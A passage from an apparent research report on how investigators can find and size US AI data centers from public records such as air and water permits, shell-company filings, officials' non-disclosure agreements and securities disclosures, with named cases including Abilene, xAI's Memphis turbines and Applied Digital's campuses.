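The estimate varies by a factor of two, even before accounting for other errors. Operators may also avoid running generators at full rating for long, which would lower all three figures somewhat.

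Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you* (2026) gives a low and a high estimate of each site's electricity use, based on the number and type of its generators. Amazon called the method misleading because it produces a range, but a single number would hide the uncertainty. QTS, a data center developer, objected more convincingly that its current electricity use is below the estimates, which project future use. A permit shows what a site may need once it is full, which can be years away.

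Estimates based on backup generator permits can be far too low for the largest AI sites. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below a data center's peak demand, increasingly so at the largest ones. At Abilene, the first permits covered 62 diesel generators, which would total 124 to 186 MW if they are all 2 or 3 MW units. But Floodlight found that in May 2025 the site's developers were saying they had contracts to secure 1.2 GW by the end of the year. An estimate based on the diesel permits would have been too low by a factor of at least six.

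The gap probably has two causes. A company that trains AI models can save its progress and resume after a power cut, so it may decide that full backup isn't worth the cost. Some developers who build their own power plants don't install backup generators, according to Business Insider.

Adding the turbines to the diesels doesn't fix the estimate, because it is unclear whether the turbines supplement the grid or replace it. The application described them as "primary and backup power," but Crusoe later told Floodlight it would use them only for backup. According to Epoch AI, the site would start on its own gas power and connect to the grid later to expand.

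A permit may also cover only the first stage of a project. The year after Abilene's developers got their first permits, they applied for 41 more turbines and 18 more diesel generators. Global Energy Monitor lists the new turbines' capacity as 1,398 MW, so the first permits covered only about a fifth of the gas power the developers eventually sought. Two former TCEQ employees told Floodlight that the agency should have required a major permit from the start. TCEQ replied that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

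A developer may seek more capacity even after getting approval for a very large plant. In February 2026, TCEQ's commissioners gave final approval for 90 turbines at Project Matador, near Amarillo. A month later, the developer applied for another 5 GW, according to a legal commentary (Hester, 2026). An investigator who finds one permit should therefore keep checking the same site for others.

### Two national searches

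In 2025, Business Insider asked every state for the air permits it had issued for data centers' backup generators, then matched the applicants to their parent companies. The blog post *American Data Centers* (2025) describes the resulting list of 1,240 sites. An update in June 2026 raised the total to 1,416 data centers in 45 states and Washington, DC, all built or approved by the end of 2025.

Companies' responses allow a rough check on Business Insider's list. Equinix, which rents out data center space, said it had 79 data centers built or under construction, and Business Insider had found permits for 56 of them, or 71%. Meta said it had 28 data centers, not the 38 listed, and that some of the others were offices. If Meta is right, about a quarter of the entries for Meta are false positives. But the disputed facilities account for only 0.2% of Business Insider's estimate of Meta's power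 use, so someone looking for large sites could ignore them.

The more serious errors are in the sizes of a few very large sites. xAI's complex in Memphis and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana look far smaller in the data than they are because they have few permitted diesel generators. Business Insider also found at least 20 permits for power plants meant to serve data centers, and it marks those data centers on its map. It says its estimates of electricity use are certainly too low.

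Other researchers inherit these errors when they reuse the list. Janosov (2026), in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data*, used it to estimate the country's current hyperscale load at 4.5 to 5 GW, which he calls a conservative lower bound. The estimate looks very conservative because ERCOT had observed almost 3.9 GW from large loads in Texas alone, though not all of those loads were data centers.

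Cleanview, a market intelligence firm, found more than 500 data centers that companies had planned but not yet opened. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes the search, which took three people most of a summer. They went through hundreds of state environmental files, including 312 pages on Longhorn in the Texas database of operating permits, and then looked up each developer's website, investor presentations and local news.

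This total includes projects found through sources other than permits. A single project in a permit might lead to another 20 on the developer's website, because developers without a tenant have a reason to advertise. The permits mattered most for projects whose owners were not publicizing them. Even for projects that are already public, Cleanview found that air permits often give turbine models and capacities that press releases omit.

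By September 2026, Cleanview was tracking 2,231 planned projects and more than 1,300 operating data centers, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. Construction Dive reported that Cleanview's count of operating data centers rose by 124% between March and August. The industry can't have doubled in five months, so unless Cleanview changed how it counts data centers, it must have added many older sites that it had missed. That would mean its March list contained fewer than half of the operating data centers it knew of by August.

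### Turbines that ran before their permits

Permit searches miss equipment that owners run without applying for a permit. In 2024, xAI brought mobile gas turbines to its new data center in Memphis so it could open before the grid could supply enough power. By the spring of 2025, environmental lawyers had aerial photographs of 35 turbines there. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, a guide for campaigners against data centers, describes all 35 as lacking pollution controls or adequate permits.

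xAI said that its temporary turbines complied with all applicable laws. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, had taken the view that mobile turbines didn't need one if they stayed for less than 364 days. In July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a combined 247 MW. An investigator who relied on issued permits would therefore have found nothing about the turbines for the site's first year, and after that would have found fewer than half of the number in the photographs.

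xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis-area data center across the state line in Mississippi. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, quotes Epoch AI's suggestion that the company may have wanted faster approval. Mississippi's environmental regulator also treated turbines on trailers as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit, and an xAI affiliate applied for a permit for 41 permanent ones. The civil rights group NAACP has sued xAI, alleging that it ran the Mississippi turbines unlawfully, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weakened the case for an exemption in January 2026, when it issued a rule that sets emission standards for temporary turbines.

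This is a large gap in the records. AFP reports that American data centers now run about 2 GW of on-site generation, most of it xAI's.

A similar case in New Jersey suggests that xAI is not the only company to do this. Floodlight and The Guardian flew a thermal drone over DataOne's data center in Vineland and saw 45 gas generators running at once. The site had no permits for them, which may violate federal law, according to Common Dreams. In both cases, outsiders could see the equipment from the air because it was outdoors and hot. Thermal imaging can therefore reveal turbines that a permit search would miss because the builder never applied.

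### Water, stormwater and building permits

Stormwater permits are less detailed than air permits but harder to avoid. Anyone who clears an acre or more for construction generally has to notify the state or the EPA, because rain can wash mud from the site into rivers. The notice gives the operator's name, the location, the area to be cleared and the expected dates. The EPA's version of the permit requires builders to file the notice at least 14 days before work starts. That leaves most neighbors too little time to respond, but it would give an investigator a start date and a reason to order a satellite image. A wetlands permit usually comes earlier and includes maps of the planned buildings, but only some sites have wetlands.

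Water records are most useful when a data center cools itself by evaporation. Epoch AI found a permit document for a Google data center in Omaha that lists a flow of 144,480 gallons per minute through its cooling towers. Engineers commonly assume 3 gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, and a cooling tower ton removes about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so the towers could remove about 212 MW. Nearly all of a data center's electricity turns into heat, so this figure also roughly estimates its power use. A large site with dry or sealed cooling may use little water, so a small water permit doesn't show that a data center is small.

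Local governments sometimes keep water figures confidential. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop The Oregonian newspaper from seeing how much water Google's data centers used, and released the figures only in December 2022. The data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water. The newspaper already knew where they were, but the case shows that a public utility can hold evidence of a site's size and refuse to release it.

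Building permits are better for following construction. Kadoa, a data company, collects them from local governments and updates its list daily. Its *US Datacenter Construction Tracker* gives each site's construction status, operator and permit value. Kadoa says in its *US Datacenter Tracker* that it has found 2,297 sites from 5,774 building permits and public facility records.

Many of these sites have little to do with AI. The largest operator on Kadoa's list is Cogent, an internet carrier with 112 sites, compared with 73 for Amazon. Kadoa also lists 57 Equinix sites, almost the same as Business Insider's 56 but well below the company's own count of 79. The two searches may have missed the same data centers, perhaps because Equinix rents space in buildings where someone else holds the permits. Or Equinix may count some buildings at the same address separately.

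Floor area is a better guide to a data center's size than the value on a building permit or registration, which often leaves out most of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to construction. At $12 billion per gigawatt, the $292 million in the Texas registration for "Llano Building 2" would pay for only 24 MW. But the Abilene campus has about 4 million square feet of buildings for 1.2 GW, and at that density Llano's 484,954 square feet could hold about 145 MW. The registered cost probably covers little more than the building.

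### What states publish, and how early

States differ in how much they publish and at what stage. Virginia has a web page listing the air permits it has issued for data centers, so an investigator there doesn't have to search for them, but the list leaves out permits that haven't been granted yet. In California, counties publish archives of environmental reviews, so an investigator has to choose a county first. Oklahoma's online portal shows the stage and date of each application.

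Texas publishes more detail than most states about large projects but gives very little notice of smaller ones. Applicants for major permits must provide a plain-language summary, which TCEQ posts during the review. The summary for the Longhorn expansion names Crusoe as the applicant, gives the coordinates and states that the power is for data center buildings. Another application, for 2,409 MW of gas power at the planned Dove Creek campus near San Angelo, became public on June 16, 2026, according to Oil and Gas Watch's *Company plans massive gas power plant for data center* (2026). San Angelo LIVE!'s *Dove Creek Data Center Has Applied for a TCEQ Permit* identified the applicant as Westline TX Holdings LLC and linked that company to Beacon Data Centers.

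Minor permits in Texas require no public notice or comment period. Abilene's developers got their first permits this way in 2024, before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025. Floodlight found that Texas had approved more than 2,100 backup generators at 38 data centers through minor permits since 2024. Investigators can still find these permits in the state's files if they know to look for them.

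Lead times vary widely, as these cases show.

| Project | Permit record | Later step | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misae Gas Power, near San Antonio | Application, December 23 | Permit, January 14 | 22 days |
| Cross Timbers power plant, Oklahoma | Application, May 9, 2025 | Permit issued | 442 days |
| 7.5 GW gas plant for Amazon, Texas | Air permits, January 2026 | Amazon's construction permits, August 2026 | About 7 months |
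| Abilene, first turbines | Minor permits, 2024 | Stargate announcement, January 2025 | Up to a year |
| Abilene, expansion | Application, 2025 | Planned start, 2027 | About 2 years |

The first two rows show how long an application can be visible before a decision. Misae's application was for 206 gas generators totaling 519 MW, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026). Someone who checked the state's files once a month could have missed it until it was approved. The Oklahoma plant needed a major permit, which involves a newspaper notice and a chance to request a public meeting. Oklahoma DEQ's *CROSS TIMBERS POWER LLC* doesn't link the plant to a data center, so the comparison covers only the speed of the two processes.

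The Amazon plant's air permits gave its location in January, well before construction, but didn't identify the customer. Amazon's construction permits followed in August, and satellite images showed that clearing had begun at the same place. Cleanview then asked Amazon, which confirmed the link.

Air permits may give less warning in future. Builders have generally needed a permit before starting construction, but in September 2025 the EPA said they could begin work on parts of a project that don't emit pollution before getting one. For a data center, that could include everything except the generators and turbines.

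## Land deals, shell companies and non-disclosure agreements

Deeds and rezoning requests often come before any permit. These local records usually show where a data center will be, but they reveal much less about who is behind it, partly because developers buy land through new companies and ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs).

### How a confidential build looks on paper

A large site may combine land from several owners, and each can ask for more money if they learn that a rich technology company needs their parcel. The Brockovich Report, the environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich's newsletter, compares this with Disney's land purchases in central Florida in the 1960s, where prices rose by more than 1,000% after the buyer's name came out. To avoid such increases, a data center developer often signs its options and deeds through a single-purpose company, usually a limited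 liability company (LLC) with no other business. In Morgan County, Indiana, landowners signed agreements with Woodland Caribou LLC a year before "Project Louie" went to the county's plan commission.

Some buyers stop hiding their identity once they own the land. Larry Padora, who chairs the county commission in Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, signed an NDA that covered the name of a data center's user. In *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, Huangpu (2026) quotes him as saying that everybody knew it was Amazon once the deed was recorded.

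Rezoning requests and council agendas are harder to search because many never use the words "data center." Local zoning codes often have no such category, so the project may appear as "light industrial," "data processing" or a "technology campus." In Ashville, Ohio, the zoning permit for a $450 million data center was on a residential form with boxes for a pool, a shed and a porch. The applicant ticked "Other" and wrote in two data centers. None of the substitute terms is strong evidence alone, since most of them also describe warehouses and factories, but a request for light industrial zoning on a large parcel beside a transmission line deserves a closer look.

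Tax deals can reveal a project's size because a company normally has to promise investment or jobs in return for a tax abatement, which reduces its taxes for a period. Louisiana's sales tax rebate for data centers requires at least $200 million of capital spending and 50 jobs, according to Business Report's *Meta’s arrival is expected to invite a new era of investment*. Accounting standards require governments to report the revenue they give up each year, but Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, complains that states don't fully do this for data centers, as Hoodline (2026) reports. Even complete reports would come too late to give advance notice of a new site.

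Officials and developers often give a project a code name, which an investigator can search for across agendas, emails and contracts. But the name can change. A data center in Palm Coast, Florida, was called "Project Orchid" until its developer, DC Blox, sold the parcel, and then became "Parakeet Gumbo," according to FlaglerLive, a local news site. Searching by the parcel's address or tax number is safer because the location stays the same when the name changes.

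Developers also reuse companies and people, which helps connect sites. An official in Farmington, Minnesota, signed an NDA with Amber Kestral LLC in March 2021 for a 150-acre data center campus. A company of the same name later turned out to be behind Meta's data center in nearby Rosemount, as Minnesota Star Tribune's *Farmington residents couldn’t get answers about a proposed data center* (2025) reports. Anyone with both documents could have guessed that Meta had considered Farmington, but Farmington would have been a false positive because nobody built the campus. Michael Montfort, the officer who connected Groot to Google's Indianapolis project, appears in state filings for at least four of Google's land companies, including Woodland Caribou.

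### From Galaxy Helios I LLC to its parent

The post *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, which advertises a permit-search service, traces an unfamiliar Texas company to its parent through a series of public records.

The blogger started with the state's weekly list of air permit registrations and removed those in the Permian Basin, an oil region with many gas engines, which left 85 company names. Three were LLCs that had little web presence and were in areas where developers were already building data centers. One of them, Galaxy Helios I LLC, had registered 120 emergency diesel generators at 984 County Road 112 in Afton, Dickens County. The number of generators hinted at the site's size, but the permit did not show the owner.

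The second record, the state comptroller's list of companies subject to Texas's business tax, showed that Galaxy Helios I had registered on January 22, 2025, about two weeks before the permit filing. A new company with 120 generators is very unlikely to be an ordinary local business. Galaxy Helios I's mailing address in Dallas was no help because it belongs to a firm that receives legal mail for thousands of companies.

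The company's contact in the permit correspondence was Austin Storms, whose title was "Co-Head of Mining and Mission Critical." The county had little conventional mining, so the title suggested cryptocurrency mining.

A securities filing from August 2025 confirmed that Galaxy Digital, a listed cryptocurrency and finance company, was the parent of Galaxy Helios I LLC. Galaxy Digital reported a $1.4 billion loan facility for the LLC in the filing.

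The last record also came from the Texas comptroller, which lists data centers that qualify for a sales tax exemption. An entry from November 7, 2025, for a second building on the campus lists Galaxy Helios II LLC as the company and CoreWeave as the operator. Tax records don't usually identify the tenant. But CoreWeave rents computing power to AI companies, so the entry doesn't show whose models will run there.

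This case was easy because the LLC's name contains the names of both the parent and the site, and Galaxy had bought Helios as a Bitcoin mine in 2022. The other two companies that the search found belonged to Stargate in Abilene and to a project that the AI company Poolside had already announced. The search therefore shows that the records can be linked, but not that it would find a data center nobody had heard of. The post also gives two different months for the permit filing, January and February 2025.

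Poolside's data center in Pecos County seemed to have stalled after a fundraising round collapsed. Then somebody registered Poolside Lf Phase 2 Dc Ops LLC on March 4, 2026, and applied for a power generation permit five days later. The mailing address was a rented mailbox in San Francisco, but the application listed Poolside's general counsel with his company email address.

The same steps can fail to identify the operator if the developer is more careful or has no famous parent company. In Indiantown, Florida, a company called Silver Fox 606 proposed a 2-million-square-foot campus on a 606-acre property. WPTV's *Proposed data center in Indiantown would impact wetlands and protected species* cites state business records that list one manager, Nelson Ferreira, who owns a construction business, and county records that show a $35 million mortgage, of which the company received $12 million in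 June 2025. The application bases its staffing estimate on a Google data center in Oregon, but this is weak evidence of Google's involvement because any consultant could have picked that example. Google didn't reply to the station, and the reporters didn't identify an operator.

### Review thresholds

A project's floor area can determine whether it appears on a public agenda. In Palm Coast, city staff can approve buildings of less than 40,000 square feet. The planning board must review larger buildings in public, starting at 40,000 square feet, and the city council must also do so for those of 100,000 square feet or more.

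A September 2024 plan for DC Blox's data center, which will also connect undersea internet cables, showed 50,460 square feet, above the lower threshold. By the summer of 2025, the plan had a 33,408-square-foot building and a 13,250-square-foot equipment yard, which together still required a public review. The city's planning manager told the applicant to explain the yard in detail because it would determine which review process the application followed. In October, staff approved a plan for 34,875 square feet without a hearing. The approved building was slightly larger than the summer version and still had a yard, so the project probably fell below the threshold because the yard no longer counted.

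The city refused FlaglerLive's requests for the records until February 27, 2026, four months after the approval. In June a DC Blox vice president said on local radio that there would be two buildings totaling about 100,000 square feet. The city's communications director and a council member said this was the first they had heard of it, according to FlaglerLive. The second building will need its own application, and the council was about to require public review for data centers of any size.

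Ten megawatts is small for an AI data center, and this one will mostly route internet traffic. But at the Abilene campus's power density, a building of just under 40,000 square feet could hold about 12 MW, enough for some 6,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the cluster Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide. A city that sets its threshold by floor area, with shops and offices in mind, may therefore allow a substantial cluster without a hearing.

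Much larger projects can avoid hearings where the zoning allows data centers "by right," meaning anyone who meets the code can build. Fairfax County, Virginia, kept this rule in some industrial and commercial zones but added a special review for data centers above a certain size. Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws* reports that SB 887, signed in September 2026, requires at least an initial environmental study for every data center project in California, even where zoning allows it by right. That should produce a public document for projects that could previously have gone ahead without one.

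### What non-disclosure agreements cover

NDAs with officials are common, at least where people have looked. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a student found them in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with data center activity. Boondoggle's *The Secret Cost of Data Centers* calls that a likely undercount. In Wisconsin, officials had signed them for four of seven major projects, according to WPR's *4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals*.

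The agreements tend to be vague. Amazon's agreement with Pennsylvania's economic development secretary covers anything marked confidential and anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential." Amazon had used almost the same words in Virginia since 2018, according to Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. The Virginia agreements often cover a project's size and its power and water demand. Culpeper County's agreement identifies the other party only as "The Company." An official who isn't sure what such a contract covers has good reason to say nothing. Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) describes a woman in Shreveport, Louisiana, who asked her mayor and several state legislators about a rumored data center and got no answer from any of them; all had signed NDAs.

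An NDA doesn't necessarily override a state's public-records law. Padora's county solicitor told him and the company that the agreement would be unenforceable for that reason. A Minnesota transparency advocate made the same argument about an NDA that five Farmington city leaders signed with Tract, a developer, in October 2023. But that NDA lets Tract seek a protective order if someone requests the company's information, so a resident could face a legal dispute before seeing anything. In Tucson, Arizona, the public learned that Amazon Web Services was behind "Project Blue" only because someone sent a journalist the wrong document.

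Non-disclosure agreements are often public records, so they can be the earliest evidence of a project, but they are also among the least reliable. Fredericksburg, Virginia, signed one with Amazon in 2018 for a project that apparently never happened, and the researchers noted that Amazon might have been looking for a warehouse site. In Farmington, one agreement concerned the campus that was never built, and another concerned a data center that officials in a neighboring township blocked.

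### How long they delay disclosure

Residents of Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people, learned late about a $3.6 billion data center campus that will draw 300 MW in its first phase. NPR's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026), published by WLRN, reconstructs the timeline from records and interviews. The developer, Applied Digital, signed NDAs with state economic development officials in December 2024 and more in January 2026 with the local board that was negotiating the deal. At least five state senators and the parish assessor also signed NDAs. The campus appeared in the documents as "Project Lightning" or "Project Pixel."

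Residents heard rumors toward the end of 2025 but couldn't confirm them. The board approved the deal on April 23, 2026, at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced the project in May, about 17 months after learning of it. By August, earthmovers were clearing the site.

Other cases vary widely, partly because people measure the delay from different points.

| Place | Start | End | Delay |
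|---|---|---|---|
| Boyce, Louisiana | First NDAs with state officials | State's announcement | About 17 months |
| Pine Island, Minnesota | Officials knew of the project | Residents learned of it | 2 years |
| Farmington, Minnesota | City leaders signed the NDA | Residents learned of the plan | More than 6 months |
| Hermantown, Minnesota | County officials knew of the project | Public learned of it | 6 months |
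| North Dakota | Applied Digital's NDA began | Company entered permitting | About 6 weeks |

The Hermantown figure comes from a county commissioner quoted by the radio station 740 The Fan. *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (Beach, 2026) attributes the North Dakota figure to the company itself, Applied Digital. Applied Digital was also the developer in Boyce, so it kept its plans confidential for about ten times as long in one state as in the other. A short NDA doesn't guarantee residents much notice. A state senator said that people living near the company's site in Harwood, North Dakota, found out only six weeks before it planned to break ground.

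### Reasons and objections

Developers' main reasons for using non-disclosure agreements are land prices and competition. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says that a rival who learns of a site can work out the developer's business plan. Towns compete too, and a developer may not want one town to know what it is discussing with another. Companies also want to protect their financing, engineering designs and the names of possible tenants, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). Some cite security, which is a better reason to withhold a floor plan than to hide plans for a building that will be visible to everyone nearby.

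Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gave NPR a different reason for the NDAs. He said news of a new campus could move the publicly traded company's share price, and an NDA warns local officials not to trade on it. That would explain a ban on sharing the news before an announcement, but not why an environmental study of the Boyce site stayed confidential after the state had announced the deal.

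Louisiana's economic development secretary argues that NDAs make companies willing to share more with officials. Critics reply that the agreements put officials in an impossible position. Craig High, a township supervisor in Pennsylvania, disliked being asked to keep a company's plans from his constituents and refused to sign. He warns that officials who do sign could be sued for either talking or staying silent. He also thinks secrecy lets a project gain so much momentum that residents can't stop it by the time they hear of it, a description that fits Boyce well.

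The land-price argument is strongest before a developer secures its parcels and much weaker afterwards. An NDA that expired when the land was bought, or some time before a public vote, would protect the developer's bargaining position and still give residents time to object. Pima County, Arizona, has adopted such a rule. According to the AI Now Institute, the county's NDAs expire 90 days before a county body votes on a project, and the county must then disclose all the details.

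### State laws and company pledges

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have proposed restricting these agreements, but few of the bills have made much progress. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reported in August 2026 that only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure. Delaware's SB 312 would ban NDAs that hide data centers of 100 MW or more, but its final status is unclear. The four bills that the governor signed on August 26 deal with power costs and taxes (WGMD, *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation*, 2026).

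Florida's SB 484 originally included a ban on NDAs, but lawmakers removed it after pressure from business groups, according to the Miami Herald. The version that became law in May 2026 lets companies keep their plans confidential for a year, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). North Dakota's bill would have let agencies revoke the permits of a company that signed an NDA with officials. *ND lawmakers reject ban on data center non-disclosure agreements* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports that the governor objected that this would punish the company for an official's violation, and that lawmakers rejected the ban in September. A Utah bill to void such agreements did not get past a Senate committee, according to the Better Utah Institute.

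Other bills are further along. New Jersey's Senate passed a ban, S-4304, in October 2026, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). Pennsylvania's House voted 171 to 31 to limit a tax exemption to data centers that pledge not to use NDAs, and the bill was pending in the state Senate in August. The same month, Governor Josh Shapiro barred the agencies he oversees from using NDAs for data center projects. His order doesn't bind townships and counties, which make most zoning decisions.

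Some companies have moved faster than the legislatures. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, and Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November. But the pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. Microsoft still uses NDAs when it buys land from private owners. Neither the pledges nor a ban on NDAs with officials would stop a company from buying land under an unfamiliar name.

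### Location and user

Local records are good evidence of a data center's location because a deed has to identify the parcel and a council has to specify which land it is rezoning. They are less useful for identifying who will use the chips, since usually nobody has to tell the county.

In West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, a data center's location became public 13 months before the name of its user. In November 2024 the parish president, Kenny Havard, said that NDAs kept him from giving specifics about the project, but that it would be "next to the paper mill" off a state highway. (He told NPR in 2026 that he had chosen not to use NDAs. The parish has since put the deal and the water and power agreements on its website.) The developer, Hut 8, broke ground in September 2025. On December 17, Hut 8 announced a 15-year, $7 billion agreement with Fluidstack, a data center operator, that would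 let Anthropic use the site, according to WBRZ's *Major AI company coming to West Feliciana data center* (2025). A search of the land records would have identified Hut 8 at best, not Fluidstack or Anthropic.

Sometimes no one can identify a data center's user because the developer hasn't chosen one yet. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, a lawyer for a proposed 1.4-million-square-foot data center told supervisors that several companies were interested and that the developer would partner with one of them after getting zoning approval.

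## Company filings, supplier statements and job postings

A developer that has signed a tenant often has to tell its investors, even if it hasn't told local residents. Investors want to know when the rent will start and how much it will be, so these disclosures often give a site's power and opening date, which land records rarely contain. The companies that supply, finance and staff the site also publish details about it.

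### Which securities filings identify a site

Listed companies in the United States must disclose information that is "material," meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. They generally have four business days to report a major contract outside their ordinary business. They must also file the text of some contracts, but they can black out terms that are both immaterial and treated by the company as confidential.

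A data center can be material to a small company but immaterial to a large one. Applied Digital (2026), which is developing the Boyce campus in Louisiana, reported revenue of $611 million for the year to May 2026. Its lease at Boyce is worth about $7.5 billion over 15 years, or $500 million a year, so investors couldn't value the company without knowing about it. The same annual sum is less than 0.2% of Microsoft's fiscal 2025 revenue.

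| Disclosure | Site | Megawatts | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease signed by a specialist developer | Usually | Usually | Planned opening |
| Debt for one building or campus | Often | Often | Repayment date |
| Supplier's contract | Rarely | Often | Start and length of contract |
| Large company's lease commitments | No | No | Range of years |
| Large company's purchase obligations | No | No | Totals by year |

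Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2024 shows how little the last two kinds reveal about individual sites. It disclosed about $108 billion of finance leases, mainly for data centers, that would begin between fiscal years 2025 and 2030. At Applied Digital's prices and with 15-year terms, that sum would pay for roughly 4 GW. But the total doesn't show how many sites Microsoft had leased or where they were.

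Some researchers try to predict the locations instead. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, gave a language model the annual reports, press releases and news coverage of six large companies and asked where each would expand. Their method gives a region a higher probability if documents about it are relevant and positive in tone. They compared their forecast of total electricity use with one from the International Energy Agency, but matching totals wouldn't show that the predicted locations are right, so the results are weak evidence for any particular site.

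### Applied Digital, campus by campus

Applied Digital's results for investors are much more specific. They describe five AI campuses with a combined 1,410 MW of leased IT power.

| Campus | Location | Leased IT power | Tenant | First operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1 | Ellendale, North Dakota | 400 MW | CoreWeave | October 2025 |
| Polaris Forge 2 | Harwood, North Dakota | 200 MW | Unnamed cloud company | Under construction |
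| Polaris Forge 3 | North Dakota | 300 MW | Another unnamed cloud company | 2027 |
| Delta Forge 1 | Boyce, Louisiana | 300 MW | Same company as Polaris Forge 3 | 2027 |
| Delta Forge 2 | "A new southern state" | 210 MW | Same company as Polaris Forge 3 | First half of 2028 |

The 150 MW "fourth building" at Polaris Forge 1 mentioned in the results is probably the campus's third for AI, though a reader might add it to three others. The other four campuses account for 1,010 of the 1,410 MW, which leaves 400 MW for Polaris Forge 1. That matches one building of 100 MW and two of 150 MW.

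The company also appears to have withheld Boyce's location from investors for a while. 3DTested's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location* reports that Applied Digital announced that it had started building a 430 MW site in the South but did not name the town, which its chief executive said he wanted to protect. The site was probably Boyce. Epoch AI assumes that a data center's peak power is 1.4 times its IT power unless a very large cloud company runs it, and at that ratio 430 MW would supply about 300 MW of IT power. An investigator looking for Delta Forge 2 could use the same ratio and search for a new load of about 300 MW in other southern states.

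When a company doesn't disclose a data center's power capacity, the lease price can help estimate it. Applied Digital's three latest leases each cost about $1.7 million a year per megawatt of IT power. At that price, Hut 8's 15-year, $7 billion agreement in West Feliciana Parish would cover 280 MW. Hut 8 reported 245 MW, so the estimate is 14% too high but still accurate enough to distinguish a large site from a small one.

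Debt gives a second estimate of a site's capacity. Applied Digital borrowed $2.15 billion to develop 200 MW at Harwood and $1.59 billion for the 150 MW building at Ellendale, or about $10.7 million per megawatt in both cases. At that rate, Galaxy's $1.4 billion loan for its Helios campus would suggest about 130 MW, close to the 133 MW Galaxy has given for the first phase. The match is partly luck, because developers borrow different shares of the cost. A loan may also pay for the chips, which cost more than twice as much as the building, and the estimate would then be far too high.

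Developers may also name a tenant because lenders want to know who will pay the rent. In its results for the previous quarter, Applied Digital told investors that CoreWeave had moved two of its leases to a subsidiary with a better credit rating and had posted a $50 million letter of credit for one of them. The largest cloud companies already have excellent credit, so a developer can call such a tenant a "high investment-grade hyperscaler" without naming it.

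Developers have an incentive to promise early opening dates, so it helps to compare those dates with what happened. In 2025, Applied Digital planned to open 100 MW at Polaris Forge 1 in the fourth quarter of that year and a second building of 150 MW in mid-2026, according to Intrinsic Alpha's *Applied Digital Corporation*. The first building opened in October 2025. On June 30, 2026, the company delivered 75 MW of the second building and described that phase as on schedule. Both buildings therefore started opening on time, but only 175 of the 250 MW was running by mid-2026.

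### What suppliers, lawyers and lenders disclose

A data center's supplier wants to publicize a large order, even if the owner wants to keep the project secret. Accounting rules also require a listed supplier to report when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, though not necessarily to name the customer.

Solaris agreed to rent 500 MW of generating equipment to Hatchbo LLC, which it described in a securities filing as an affiliate of a global technology company. Reuters' *Solaris Power Solutions Secures 10-Year Equipment Rental Deal for AI Data Center*, an automated brief, adds that the rental starts on January 1, 2027, and that Hatchbo can extend it by five years. The brief refers to Hatchbo's "data centers," so the equipment may go to more than one site. An investigator would know roughly how much generation to look for and when, but not the location.

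Hunterbrook Media tried to identify Hatchbo's owner from the people who had registered it. One of them, Pamela Gregorski, appears as an officer of 78 companies in a public database. Six had links to data center projects, and four of them were confirmed Meta companies. The other two were Hatchbo and J5 LLC, the developer of a proposed data center in Piqua, Ohio. Gregorski works for a firm that registers companies for many clients, so her name alone is weak evidence of Meta's involvement. The evidence linking J5 to Meta is much stronger, because J5's annual filing in Nevada lists the address of a building at Meta's headquarters.

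Another Solaris contract started at 500 MW and grew to 900 MW. Solaris formed a joint venture with the customer, called Stateline Power, and sought $550 million in loans, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Solaris Updates Joint Venture Agreement With ‘Major’ Data Center Operator*. Solaris did not disclose the data center's operator or location. But Hunterbrook Media describes Hatchbo, which signed later, as apparently Solaris's first major data center customer other than xAI. If so, the operator in the earlier deal was xAI.

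Private companies don't have to file accounts with the securities regulator, but their advisers tend to publicize their deals. In October 2024, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) announced that it had represented Crusoe in the Abilene deal and that two 100 MW data centers would open in 2025 as the first phase of a 1.2 GW campus. According to Asplund's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, OpenAI and its partners didn't mention Crusoe when they announced Stargate three months later. Asplund also names Blue Owl and JPMorgan as sources of finance and Oracle as the company that would lease the site.

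Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* then gave details that owners rarely publish. Crusoe wanted to show that its buildings were efficient and its construction fast, so it described all eight buildings and said it planned to complete them in 2026. It reported that it had handed over the main parts of the first data hall in April 2025, less than a year after breaking ground. It didn't name the tenant in its description of the site.

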